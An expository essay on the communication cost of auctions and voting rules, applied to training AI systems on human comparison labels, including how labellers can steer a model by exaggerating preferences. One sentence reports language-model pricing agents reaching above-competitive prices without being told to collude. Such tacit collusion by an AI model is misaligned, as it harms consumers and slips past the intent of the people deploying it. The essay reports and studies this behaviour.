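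With a million people and 100 kinds of goods, announcing who should take what would require about 6.6 million bits. Cummings and colleagues show that, when supplies are large, a message of order L·log(N·L) bits is enough to serve nearly as many people as possible, where N is the number of people and L is the number of kinds of goods. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,700 bits here. They also show that guaranteeing any fixed share of the maximum takes at least order L bits, so the length of the message depends mainly on the number of kinds of goods and hardly at all on the number of people.

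The message resembles a list of prices, but ordinary prices would not work when people are indifferent between goods. Suppose a million people like two goods equally, and there are 500,000 of each. The right prices are equal, so everyone might choose the same good. Cummings and colleagues therefore calculate prices for a slightly altered problem, in which each person chooses a mixture of goods and incurs a small penalty for concentrating on one. The half-and-half mixture is then each person's single best choice. If everyone picks a good at random in the proportions of their mixture, only about 400 of the million people miss out on average.

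The saving disappears if every good is unique, because there are then as many kinds of goods as people. The broadcast must be as long as the list of who gets what, up to a logarithmic factor.

This result separates finding a price from communicating it, two tasks that Hayek's tin example combines. Once someone has the right price for tin, a few digits are enough to coordinate everyone who uses tin, but finding that price takes information nobody has at the outset. Cummings and colleagues observe that real buyers rarely take part in the repeated bidding that would compute prices from scratch. They suggest that market prices already contain information about what kinds of buyers are likely to turn up.

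### Who has to run the exchange

A central authority could run the whole auction. It would announce the prices, decide who gets a good that several people have named, and choose when to stop. It would only need to tell people the current prices and whether they still held a good. Lange and Lerner wanted a planning board to do something close to this, which is why Dobzinski and colleagues leave such boards out of their comparison.

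A market in which everyone submits one sealed order and trading then closes is a one-shot protocol, so the one-shot bounds apply to it. The theorems show an advantage for asking again after hearing the first answers. They do not show an advantage for private ownership or for leaving the decision with the people concerned. Dobzinski and colleagues call the theorems support for Hayek, which is fair only if central planning means asking once. Some planners may work that way, but the theorems do not show that they have to.

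### Comparison data as a one-shot report

None of these papers is about training AI systems, so applying them there is an inference. The closest parallel to a one-shot report is a fixed dataset of comparisons, where a developer chooses all the pairs of responses in advance and annotators label them once. Such a dataset is more restrictive than a one-shot protocol, because annotators can only answer the developer's questions, while participants in a one-shot protocol can put anything in their messages. The one-shot lower bounds would therefore also apply to the dataset if it were used to solve the same allocation problem.

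AI systems usually do not have to solve the same problem. The hard cases depend on many people wanting the same scarce items, whereas giving one user a polite answer does not prevent another from getting one. People who must share a single policy may disagree about it, but they are not competing for scarce items. Later ballots can also save communication in voting, but showing this requires separate arguments. The analogy is much closer for an AI system that assigns computing time or hospital appointments. If it asks each patient once for a preferred slot, everyone may name the same few popular mornings. If it then shows the patients who missed out which slots are left, it is using the protocol from the table.

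Retraining a model on comparisons of its own latest responses is a form of repeated exchange, and so is choosing each batch of questions based on earlier answers. Collecting ten times as many labels on a fixed list of questions is still one-shot, because it only makes the messages longer. The developer can ask different people in each round, as in the protocol where everyone speaks once, and the annotators don't have to see each other's answers. In Mehra and colleagues' model, each person answers the question he is asked, and the centre chooses that question using what it has learned from others.

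In theory, the number of rounds is not much of an obstacle either. A million people would need about five rounds, multiplied by an unknown constant, and a developer who repeatedly retrains on fresh comparisons may already run that many. The one-shot bounds are therefore an argument against freezing the data when preferences interact, not against central training. The length of each round may be a bigger obstacle, since human labelling can take weeks. Software agents that answer on people's behalf could finish a round in seconds, but how well they represent those people in real markets is an empirical question.

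## The added cost when people may misreport

The protocols described so far work only if people follow them. The lower bounds still hold when people lie, but the upper bounds may fail. In the three-bit protocol for one object, person 1 announces his valuation first. If he wants the object, he does best to announce 3, whatever it is worth to him. A truthful mechanism uses payments or rules to make honest reporting in each person's interest, but working out the right payments can require information that finding the allocation does not.

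### Payments that reward honesty

Economists usually start from the revelation principle. It says that if a mechanism gives self-interested people a best strategy for every valuation they might have, then another mechanism can achieve the same result by asking them for their full valuations, with honesty as each person's best strategy. In this second mechanism, a centre collects the valuations and plays each person's original strategy for him. Lying would only make the centre play the strategy for a different valuation, which the person had no reason to play in the original mechanism.

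This lets theorists study incentives without considering every possible exchange of messages. But it is useless as advice to a designer when full valuations are too long to report.

The best-known way to reward honesty is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. The centre chooses the allocation with the highest reported welfare, and each person pays

(the best welfare the others could have without him) − (the others' welfare in the chosen allocation).

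Suppose person 1 values item a at 4, item b at 3 and the pair at 5, while person 2 values either item at 3 and the pair at 4. The best allocation gives a to person 1 and b to person 2, for a total of 7. Without person 1, person 2 would get both items, worth 4 to her, instead of one worth 3. Person 1 pays the difference of 1, for a net gain of 3. If he claims the pair is worth 9, he gets both items but pays 4, for a net gain of only 1.

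His net gain is always the true welfare of the allocation minus 4, the most that person 2 could have had alone. He cannot change the 4, so he wants welfare to be as high as possible, and an honest report lets the centre find the maximum.

This reasoning requires the centre to find the exact optimum. Suppose the greedy protocol is again allocating the two computing sessions, and the morning is worth 1.01 to person 1 and 1 to person 2, while the afternoon is worth 1 to person 1 alone. If person 1 is honest, he gets the morning, pays 1 for displacing person 2 and gains 0.01. If he says the morning is worth only 0.9, person 2 gets it, and person 1 gets the afternoon for free and gains 1. His lie raises welfare only because he knew what person 2 wanted. When people misreport based on guesses about what others want, the protocol's guarantee no longer holds.

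### The communication cost of selfishness

In *The communication cost of selfishness*, Fadel and Segal (2009) asked how many extra bits a protocol needs when people are selfish. In one example, person 1 values an object at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and person 2 values it at any number from 0 to 5. If both are honest, they need three bits, two for person 1 to report their valuation and one for person 2 to say who gets the object.

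No payments can make this protocol truthful. If two of person 1's reports both win him the object, he must pay the same for each, or he would send the cheaper one. So he pays the same price whenever he wins. If that price is 2.5 or less, he gains by announcing 4 when he values the object at 3 and person 2 values it at 3.5. If it is more than 2.5, he gains by announcing 1 to avoid buying when he values the object at 2 and she values it at 1.5. The right price is close to person 2's valuation, which can't be determined from her single bit. No other three-bit protocol can be made truthful either, but five bits are enough.

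When the goal is the exact best outcome, the extra communication is small. At the end, everyone reports what the chosen outcome is worth to them, and the centre pays each person the sum of the other people's reports. This gives everyone a reason to maximise total welfare. With ten people and eight-bit values, the reports add 80 bits. However, with a million people, the centre would pay out 999,999 times the total welfare.

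VCG payments avoid the deficit, but the simple way to calculate them is to find the best allocation again with each person left out in turn, which multiplies the communication by roughly N. *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2008) shows that this method is close to the best possible in several cases with many copies of each item. When there is only one copy of each item and each person wants only one item, verifying the payments requires no extra communication.

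For other goals, Fadel and Segal prove an upper limit on the extra communication. Each person can report in advance what they would say at every point of a protocol, which turns the protocol into a one-shot report. If any payments can make the goal compatible with self-interest, some payments do so for the one-shot version. A 20-bit protocol becomes a one-shot report of at most 1,048,575 bits.

Preventing misreporting can require far more communication. Suppose a manager wants one of 1,000 results, and an expert knows which of 1,000 actions produces each result but has his own favourite actions. If both are honest, the manager names the result and the expert names the action, which takes 20 bits. But a selfish expert who has heard the goal will name an action he likes. If he must instead say which action produces each result before hearing the goal, he has no reason to lie, because he has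 the same chance of each action whatever he says. This full description takes about 8,500 bits, and Fadel and Segal show that no truthful protocol is much shorter.

In that example, honesty only has to be best on average, given what the expert believes about the manager. Most work on auctions requires ex-post truthfulness, which means that honesty must be best whatever valuations the others have, as long as they follow the protocol too. Fadel and Segal knew of no case where this requirement added much communication.

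*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-person example in which keeping people honest takes far more communication than honest people would need. Bob holds a string of, say, a million binary digits. Alice's type points to one position in the string, and the digit there helps decide which of two neighbouring outcomes she gets. Honest people need 23 bits, 22 for Alice's type and one for Bob's answer. To keep Alice honest, her payments for the two outcomes linked to position i must differ by almost exactly 2^i if the digit there is 1, and by almost nothing if it is 0. Her payments for all the outcomes together therefore reveal Bob's whole string, so computing them takes on the order of a million bits. Payments that large are absurd, but Rubinstein and colleagues report that Dobzinski and Ron obtained a similar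 gap with three people and payments of ordinary precision.

### Menus and the first gap for auctions

These examples fix the outcome for each set of valuations. If an auctioneer only wants a good share of the maximum welfare, many rules might achieve it. Proving that truthfulness requires extra communication here therefore means ruling out every truthful mechanism, including very strange ones.

In a truthful mechanism, once the others' valuations are fixed, each person in effect faces a menu of bundles at prices his own report cannot change, and he gets the bundle he likes best at those prices. Taxation complexity is the number of bits needed to specify which of the possible menus a person faces. Dobzinski proved in 2016 that, in rich enough settings, if a truthful mechanism uses polynomial communication, then a person's menu can also be learned with polynomial communication.

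With two people, person 1's menu depends only on person 2's valuation, so person 2 could work it out without hearing anything from person 1. This makes back-and-forth communication much less useful. Dobzinski showed that if a deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication guarantees some share of the best welfare for two people with XOS valuations, then a one-shot protocol can guarantee the same share. Any limit on the share that such one-shot protocols can guarantee therefore also applies to these truthful mechanisms, however many rounds they use.

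*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof of a gap between the welfare that truthful mechanisms and honest buyers can guarantee with polynomial communication. It showed that a one-shot protocol without randomness needs exponential communication to guarantee two XOS buyers more than 3/4 − 1/240 of the best welfare, or about 74.6 percent. Dobzinski's theorem extends this limit to truthful mechanisms. Honest buyers can reach 75 percent with polynomial communication, so the proven gap is under half a percentage point.

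Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, found a wider gap with three people, where one may want only a single bundle and the other two have subadditive valuations. With polynomial communication, a mechanism can get half the best possible welfare if people report honestly, but a truthful mechanism can get at most 36.6 percent. Suppose the two subadditive people would have a combined welfare of 1 if they shared all the items. The mechanism must price the third person's bundle without using his report. If he values it at just over the price p, he buys it, and the leftover items may be worthless to the others, so welfare is about p when 1 was possible. If he values it at just under p, he refuses, and the mechanism can find an allocation worth only about 1/2 to the others when the best possible welfare may have been about 1 + p. At p = 0.366, both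 cases give about 36.6 percent of the best welfare, and any other price makes one of them worse.

### Honesty whatever the others do

Ex-post truthfulness assumes that the others follow the protocol. Suppose two people bid in turn for an object, and the winner pays the other's bid. Person 1 values it at 4. If person 2 has decided to bid 100 after hearing "4" but 0 after hearing "3", person 1 does better by saying 3. No honest bidder would behave like person 2, so the auction is truthful in the ex-post sense. A dominant-strategy mechanism must make honesty best even against such behaviour. Sealed bids would achieve this here, but in general, preventing people from reacting to each other loses the benefits of interaction. Rubinstein and colleagues constructed a case in which this stronger requirement again increases the necessary communication exponentially.

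*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, October 2026) shows that requiring dominant strategies also lowers the welfare that ordinary auctions can guarantee with polynomial communication. When bidders have substitute valuations, VCG finds the best allocation with polynomial communication and is truthful in the ex-post sense. But with L items, no deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism that uses polynomial communication can guarantee more than about ((log L)/L)^(1/7) of the best welfare, provided that honest bidders never lose money and the mechanism never pays bidders. Ignoring constants, that is about 39 percent for 10,000 items and 8 percent for a billion.

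The table gives the shares possible with polynomial communication, ignoring constants where L appears. The truthful columns cover mechanisms without randomness.

| Valuations | Honest people | Ex-post truthful | Dominant-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, XOS | 75% | at most 74.6% | at most 74.6% |
| Three people, subadditive or wanting one bundle | 50% | at most 36.6% | at most 36.6% |
| Many people, substitutes | 100% | 100% | falls towards 0 as L grows |
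| Many people, XOS | 63% | between √((log L)/L) and 63% | falls towards 0 as L grows |
| Many people, unrestricted | 1/√L | between (log L)/L and 1/√L | (log L)/L |

The ranges in the ex-post column are very wide. For 10,000 items and XOS valuations, the best known mechanism guarantees about 3 percent, and nobody has proved that 63 percent is impossible. Randomized mechanisms can do much better. Some set prices, visit people one at a time and let each person buy their favourite bundle, so nobody can influence the prices they face. For XOS valuations, the best guarantee of a randomized mechanism shrinks only in proportion to 1/(log log L)².

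### How a labeller gains by exaggerating

Auctions can charge people for what they get, but preference training usually has no payments that depend on what people report. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators, users and people hired to attack a model may all have reasons to steer it once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two labellers and two features, say brevity and warmth. A balanced reply scores 1/2 on each. A curt reply scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. Labeller 1 cares only about brevity and labeller 2 only about warmth, so the balanced reply is worth 1 in total and the curt one 3/4. A developer who learns each labeller's weights and maximizes the sum will choose the balanced reply.

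Labeller 1 can do better by labelling as if he disliked warmth as much as he liked brevity. The balanced reply then seems worth 0 to him and the curt one 3/4, so the reported totals are 1/2 and 3/4. So the developer chooses the curt reply, which raises labeller 1's value from 1/2 to 3/4 and gives labeller 2 nothing.

One labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose 99 people each mildly prefer reply A, and the hundredth benefits slightly from reply B, which is full of bullet points that nobody cares about. If she labels as if bullet points mattered enormously to her, she can outweigh the other 99, and welfare falls from its maximum to almost nothing.

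### Training that resists exaggeration

Training is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with N labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/N of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if a voting rule without randomness can select three or more alternatives and nobody can manipulate it, it always picks one particular voter's favourite. That favourite may be worth 1 to him and nothing to anyone else, while his second choice is worth nearly 1 to everybody, so the rule achieves only about 1/N of the best possible welfare. Choosing the voter at random doesn't improve the bound.

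Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this result by making additional assumptions. The developer estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median weight on each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. If three people's weights on warmth are 0, 1 and 2, the median stays at 1 even if the third person reports 100. The method assumes that values are linear in known features and that the policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The choice between the balanced and the curt reply violates the second assumption, because more brevity means less warmth.

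Under these assumptions, a labeller's possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons he makes. With K features and b comparisons from each of N labellers, the loss of welfare is at most about

√(K/N) + N·√(K/b),

ignoring constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. For the second term to be as small as the first, each person must make about N³ comparisons, or a million each for 100 labellers. This is an upper bound, so the method may need fewer, but a developer who pools everyone's labels has no need to estimate each person's weights at all.

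The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more labellers join, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. If 60 percent of people give warmth a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it +5, the average is +1.4 but the median is −1, and more data will not close the gap.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in another way. It treats a system's behaviour as a long list of choices between two responses and decides each by a separate vote. Each vote records only which response a person picks, so exaggerating has no effect. The paper also shows that strategyproof training, like a truthful auction, amounts to offering each person a menu that only other people's reports can change.

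Ordinary training on pooled labels can come close to such a vote. If values are linear and users' queries resemble the training queries, the fitted model gives everyone the same expected welfare as answering each query the way a randomly drawn labeller would. If people always choose the response they prefer, nobody can gain by lying. If their choices are noisier, someone who prefers a response by one point would choose it 73 percent of the time when honest, and can gain influence by choosing it every time. The result also covers only a model that answers in the proportions the labels suggest. A developer who pushes the model further towards the highest-scoring responses generally loses the protection against lying.

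Votes don't record how much people care. If a few people feel strongly and most lean weakly the other way, following a random labeller can yield an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the losses there were limited. The 1/N bound therefore seems a poor forecast of typical losses, though their estimates assume that the features capture what people care about.

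When labels concern facts, the developer can check them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers drivers who report traffic conditions that road sensors later confirm. The platform gives more weight to people whose reports prove accurate, so honesty is the best way to gain influence. Its total loss relative to always following the most accurate driver grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per round tends to zero. If the platform uses a median instead, the loss per round does not tend to zero. The developer has no comparable way to check whether someone really prefers a warmer reply.

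### Whether decentralized designs escape

The problem remains if a market replaces the developer. The bounds on truthful mechanisms apply to every protocol, including those in which software agents bid for their owners over many rounds. Buyers can also misreport, for example by holding back demand to keep a price down. Lahaie and Parkes describe auctions with rising prices that make sincere bidding an equilibrium, but these auctions rely on computing VCG payments.

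Software agents can also keep prices high without explicitly lying. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models acting as pricing agents reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They learn to do this without communicating with each other, and the classical definitions of resistance to lying by groups do not cover this behavior.

Answering each user separately avoids most of the problem, whether or not a central developer provides the answers. If a user's report affects only his own answers, lying about his tastes gets him worse answers and changes nobody else's. He still has a reason to lie about himself when he wants something the developer's shared limits forbid.

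## How many bits a vote needs

A developer who puts the same limits on everyone's answers is choosing one of m alternatives for the whole group. Segal showed that finding the exact best alternative requires nearly everyone to report their preferences almost completely. Voting theorists have therefore asked how close a group can get to the best alternative if each person is honest but sends only b bits.

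The loss in welfare is measured by distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the worst-case ratio between the highest possible welfare and the welfare of the chosen alternative. A distortion of 1 means the chosen alternative always has the highest possible welfare, and a distortion of 5 guarantees at least a fifth of it.

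### What a ranking leaves out

Three voters choose between A and B, and each voter's two values add up to 1. Voters 1 and 2 prefer A and voter 3 prefers B, but their values could be either of these:

| Values for A / B | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority barely cares | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0 / 1 | 1.02 / 1.98 |
| Majority cares a lot | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 2.49 / 0.51 |

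The rankings are the same in both rows, so a rule that uses only rankings must choose the same alternative in both. Choosing A gives about half the best welfare in the first row, while choosing B gives about a fifth in the second. A is the safer choice, but any rule that uses only rankings risks losing nearly half of the best welfare.

Without the condition that each voter's values add up to 1, voter 3 might value B at a million, and rankings could guarantee nothing. But the condition gives someone who hardly cares about the decision as much weight as someone whose life depends on it.

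With more alternatives, the losses can be much larger. Under plurality, each of N voters names a favourite among m alternatives, so the winner is the favourite of at least N/m voters. Each of those voters values it at 1/m or more, so its welfare is at least N/m². No alternative can be worth more than N in total, so the distortion is at most m², which is a million for 1,000 alternatives.

Asking for full rankings doesn't improve this by much if the rule is deterministic, meaning it uses no randomness. In the hard case with 1,000 alternatives, 998 of them are each the favourite of an equal share of voters. The remaining two are X and Y. Half the voters rank X second and the other half rank Y second. If the rule picks one of the favourites, the few voters who rank it first may value everything at 1/1,000, while half of all voters value Y at 1/2. Y is then worth about 250,000 times as much as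 the winner. Picking X or Y is no safer, because the voters who rank it second may care only about their first choice.

Choosing the winner by lottery can achieve lower distortion. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) gives a randomized rule for rankings with distortion of order √m, about 32 here. No rule for rankings can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

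### Ballots that ask how much

In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) designed the ballot and the counting rule together. Each voter names a set number of favourites and puts each in a value band, such as "between 0.06 and 0.25". The centre adds up these rough values and picks the alternative with the highest total. The table compares ballots for 1,000 alternatives when the counting rule uses no randomness, and it ignores constant factors in the distortion.

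| Ballot | Bits per voter | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Favourite, plus one bit on its value | 11 | 32,000 |
| Full ranking | 8,530 | 1,000,000 |
| Rough value for every alternative | 3,500 | 4 |

Rough values take less than half as many bits as a ranking and give a far stronger guarantee about the outcome. Most of a ranking's bits go to ordering alternatives that the voter may hardly value.

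A fixed ballot of fewer than ten bits with a deterministic count guarantees nothing. It allows fewer than 1,000 possible messages, so for some pair of alternatives, a voter who cares only about one must send the same message as a voter who cares only about the other. If everybody sends that message, the centre can't tell which of the two has all the value and which has none.

Mandal, Shah and Woodruff (2020), in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, determined how many bits each voter must send to achieve distortion d with m alternatives. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is m/d if the question is fixed in advance and m/d³ if the centre draws a question at random and puts it to everyone. For 1,000 alternatives and a distortion of 5, that is 200 bits with a fixed question and 8 with a random one.

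The logarithmic factors are large for 1,000 candidate policies, however. The fixed ballot actually needs about 1,100 bits. The randomized ballot has a factor of log³ m, which is about 1,000, so its 8 bits become roughly 8,000, more than it takes to give a rough value for every policy. The m/d³ formula describes how the number of bits grows for very large m, so a developer with 1,000 policies can't use it alone to estimate the length of a ballot.

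The m/d bound comes from cases like the following. Each of ten groups of voters has a list of 100 of the m = 1,000 alternatives, values those equally, and places no value on the others. If the lists don't overlap, all alternatives are equally good. If one alternative is on many of the lists, it is several times better than the rest, and a rule with low distortion has to find it. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of m bits from the ten groups together, or m/10 from each.

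Randomness helps because the centre needs only the total welfare of each alternative. It announces random weights, and each voter uses them to calculate a few weighted sums of his own values. Adding these up across voters gives the centre the same weighted sums of total welfare. With them, it can draw an alternative with probability roughly proportional to the square of its total welfare. After 4m/d³ draws, which is 32 here, the centre picks the drawn alternative with the highest estimated welfare. An alternative that is much better than the rest has a good chance of being drawn, and if there isn't one, a typical draw is good enough.

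Both bounds apply to a one-shot report in which everyone answers the same question. Mandal and colleagues think a common ballot is natural in an election, but they cite a result by Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia that log m bits per voter (ten here) achieve constant distortion without a common ballot. This could work by having each voter name one alternative at random, with a probability equal to his value for it. An alternative's expected number of votes then equals its welfare. With a million voters, an alternative worth 0.01 to the average voter gets about 10,000 votes, give or take 100.

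Different annotators of AI responses already answer different questions, so a developer has no reason to treat the m/d bound as a limit. But the random vote requires people to know their values as numbers, which may be reasonable for software agents but is doubtful for most people.

### When distance determines preferences

Distortion is much lower if preferences have a geometric form. In metric voting, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and voters rank nearer alternatives higher. The aim is to choose the alternative with the smallest total distance to the voters. Distortion is the chosen alternative's total distance divided by the smallest possible total.

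No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. For example, A and B could be one unit apart, with half the voters at B and the other half midway between the two but ranking A first. The vote is tied, so the rule might choose A, whose average distance from the voters is 3/4, three times B's average of 1/4. A rule that chooses B does equally badly if the positions are reversed.

Reaching 3 in a single round takes a long ballot. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved that if each voter sends b bits, the distortion of a deterministic one-shot rule is at least

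(2m − 4)/b − 1.

For 1,000 alternatives, this is about 199 with ten bits and 19 with 100 bits. Getting down to 3 takes at least 499 bits.

Plurality shows why short ballots do badly. If 1,000 voters each name a different favourite, the rule must pick an alternative w that only one of them named. The other 999 could be at distance zero from every alternative except w, and one unit from w. The voter who named w could be half a unit from every alternative. The total distance is then 999.5 for w and 0.5 for any other alternative, a ratio of 1,999.

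Kempe's bound assumes that the rule is deterministic, that there is a single round, and that every voter encodes a ranking in the same way. Far fewer bits can be enough if any one of these assumptions is dropped.

A randomized rule can ask one randomly chosen voter for her favourite and adopt it. This takes ten bits in total from the entire population and has an expected distortion of just under 3, though an unlucky draw can be far worse. According to *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026), the lowest expected distortion that any randomized rule can guarantee is between 2.11 and 2.14.

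If voters can answer different questions, one bit each may be enough. Kempe notes that asking each voter to compare a randomly chosen pair of alternatives gives distortion close to 5 when there are enough voters. But 1,000 alternatives form 499,500 pairs, so even 100 answers per pair would require about 50 million voters. Preference labels are also one-bit comparisons, but training a model on them differs from counting votes, so its distortion has to be worked out separately.

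### Twenty bits and a long queue

A deterministic rule that uses several rounds can reach a distortion of 3 with very short messages. In *Plurality Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2022), each alternative starts with one point for every voter who likes it best. The voters then take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points. The last alternative to run out of points wins.

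Five voters might use this to choose between blunt, neutral and gentle replies. Two like blunt best and gentle least, two like gentle best and blunt least, and one likes neutral best and blunt least. Blunt and gentle start with two points each and neutral with one. The two voters who like blunt best remove both of gentle's points. Then the voter who likes neutral best and one of the voters who like gentle best remove both of blunt's points. Only neutral has a point left for the last voter to remove, so it wins.

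The proof that this achieves distortion 3 pairs each voter v with the voter u whose point v removed. The winner w still had points at that moment, so v likes w at least as much as u's favourite. For any other alternative o, the distance from v to u's favourite is at most the sum of the distances from v to o, from o to u, and from u to u's favourite. The last of these is at most the distance from u to o, so the distance from v to w is at most v's distance to o plus twice u's. Every voter appears once as v and once as u, so the total distance from voters to w is at most three times the total for o.

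Each voter sends a favourite and a veto, which takes 20 bits for 1,000 alternatives. But each veto depends on the earlier ones, so a million voters need about a million rounds.

The tree version by Chen and colleagues needs far fewer rounds. In the first round everyone names a favourite, and voters with the same favourite form a group. The protocol then combines a few groups at a time. The voters in each combined group rank only those groups' winners, and the centre runs Plurality Veto on these short rankings to find a new winner. This continues until one group remains. All the contests at one level of the tree take place in the same round, and each level adds at most 2 to the distortion, so with r rounds the distortion is at most 2r − 1.

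For a million voters and 1,000 alternatives, this works out as follows:

| Protocol | Rounds | Bits per voter | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 1 | 8,530 | 3 |
| Tree | 3 | 245 | 5 |
| Tree | 4 | 75 | 7 |
| Tree | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Plurality Veto, one voter at a time | about 1,000,000 | 20 | 3 |

Three or four rounds seem the best compromise for a developer, since a million would take too long. Using eleven rounds instead of four saves only 55 bits and makes the guarantee three times worse.

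Chen and colleagues also prove that any deterministic protocol for N voters with distortion at most d, where d is at least 3, needs at least 2N/(d + 1) bits in total, even with two alternatives and unlimited rounds. For a million voters and a distortion of 3, that is 500,000 bits, or only half a bit per voter. With fewer bits, the centre would learn nothing about the preferences of more than half the voters, and all of those voters might prefer the alternative it rejects.

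### Whether distances fit

Most of these savings depend on the metric assumption, which can fail in ordinary cases. For example, one recipe assistant might flag allergens while another doesn't. A user without allergies is perfectly happy with both, so he is at distance 0 from each. If a user with a nut allergy is at distance 0 from the first assistant, the metric assumption implies that she is also at distance 0 from the second, even though its recipes might kill her. The same problem arises whenever some people are indifferent to something that others care about strongly.

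A developer who doesn't know whether to assume metric voting or arbitrary values can use a deterministic rule from *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023). The rule drops alternatives with few first-place votes and then runs Plurality Veto on the rest. Its distortion is about 9 in metric voting and of order m² for arbitrary values, where m is the number of alternatives. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can improve on order m², but with 1,000 alternatives that is about a million. If the developer doubts that distances describe voters' preferences, asking voters for rough values is a better precaution.

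### Computing a familiar rule exactly

A group may instead want the winner under a particular voting rule, regardless of the rule's distortion. *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) works out how many bits the common rules require, counting only the bits voters send and allowing any number of rounds. With 1,000 alternatives, and ignoring constant factors, each voter must send 10 bits for plurality and 1,000 for a knockout contest between alternatives. The Borda rule, which gives points for each position in a ranking, requires 10,000 bits per voter, about as many as a full ranking takes.

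They did not settle how many bits are needed for instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first choices. In their protocol, voters name a favourite and name another only when theirs is eliminated. When k alternatives remain, the next one eliminated has at most N/k supporters. Summed over all the eliminations, this means the average voter names at most about 7.5 alternatives, which takes 75 bits. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, used a fooling set to prove that every protocol needs on the order of (log m)² bits per voter, so this one can be improved by at most a constant factor. The requirement falls to the order of log m if the alternatives lie on a line, for example from most to least cautious, and each voter's preferences decline in both directions from a favourite point.

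A voting rule that takes more bits to compute exactly does not necessarily produce more welfare. Borda is among the rules that need the most bits, yet Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that its distortion is unbounded when voters' values can be arbitrary.

### When nobody can list the alternatives

For ten candidate policies, or even 1,000, the amount of communication needed is moderate. People can give a rough value for each policy, and a developer can feasibly collect a few thousand bits from each person.

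Thirty interacting rules create about a billion possible policies. With that many, achieving a distortion of 5 takes on the order of 200 million bits per voter if values are arbitrary and every voter gets the same fixed question. In metric voting, a deterministic one-shot rule needs over 500 million bits per voter to achieve a distortion of 3, but Plurality Veto needs only 60, because each voter names two policies and each name takes 30 bits.

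Even that advantage disappears when the alternatives are all the possible behaviours of a model. With two possible responses to each of a million prompts, there are 2^1,000,000 behaviours, and naming one takes a million bits. A voter also couldn't work out which one she liked best, because she would have to consider all million prompts. Counting bits understates this effort, since, as Kempe points out, a voter may have to work out her whole ranking before she can send even a short message about it.

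A developer can draw up a shortlist, but voters then give no information about the policies left off it. Mandal and colleagues show that voting on a random shortlist of s alternatives multiplies the distortion by at most about 4m/s, which is 400 for ten policies out of 1,000. A developer who chooses the shortlist carefully will probably do much better, but this isn't guaranteed. The developer can also assume that a policy's value is the sum of its values on individual prompts, much as preference training does when annotators judge one prompt at a time.

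## What pairwise comparisons tell a central trainer

The ballots in the previous section ask voters for favourites, rankings or rough values. AI developers mostly collect one-bit comparisons from many anonymous people, who sometimes pick the response they like less. Developers can buy millions of these comparisons, but when everyone must share one policy, in some cases no number of comparisons is enough to find the best one, even if everyone answers honestly.

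### Why mistakes are informative

Suppose 60 percent of people value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. On average, B is worth 0.70 and A 0.36, so an assistant that gives everyone the same response should give B. A developer who sees only comparison labels has to infer which response is better on average from how often people prefer A.

We assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with their own values in place of the fitted scores, and that everyone has the same beta. A higher beta means more reliable choices.

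| beta | Someone in the majority picks A | Someone in the minority picks B | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | nearly 100% | 53% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 60% |

When beta is 5, people in the majority only slightly prefer A, so they often pick B and many of their labels cancel out. People in the minority strongly prefer B and almost always pick it. B, the better response, therefore wins most comparisons. When beta is 20, the majority's slight preference shows up in 88 percent of their labels, while the minority's labels, which were already almost unanimous, barely change. A now wins most comparisons, so the developer chooses the worse response. The result switches at a beta of about 16, and above that, collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

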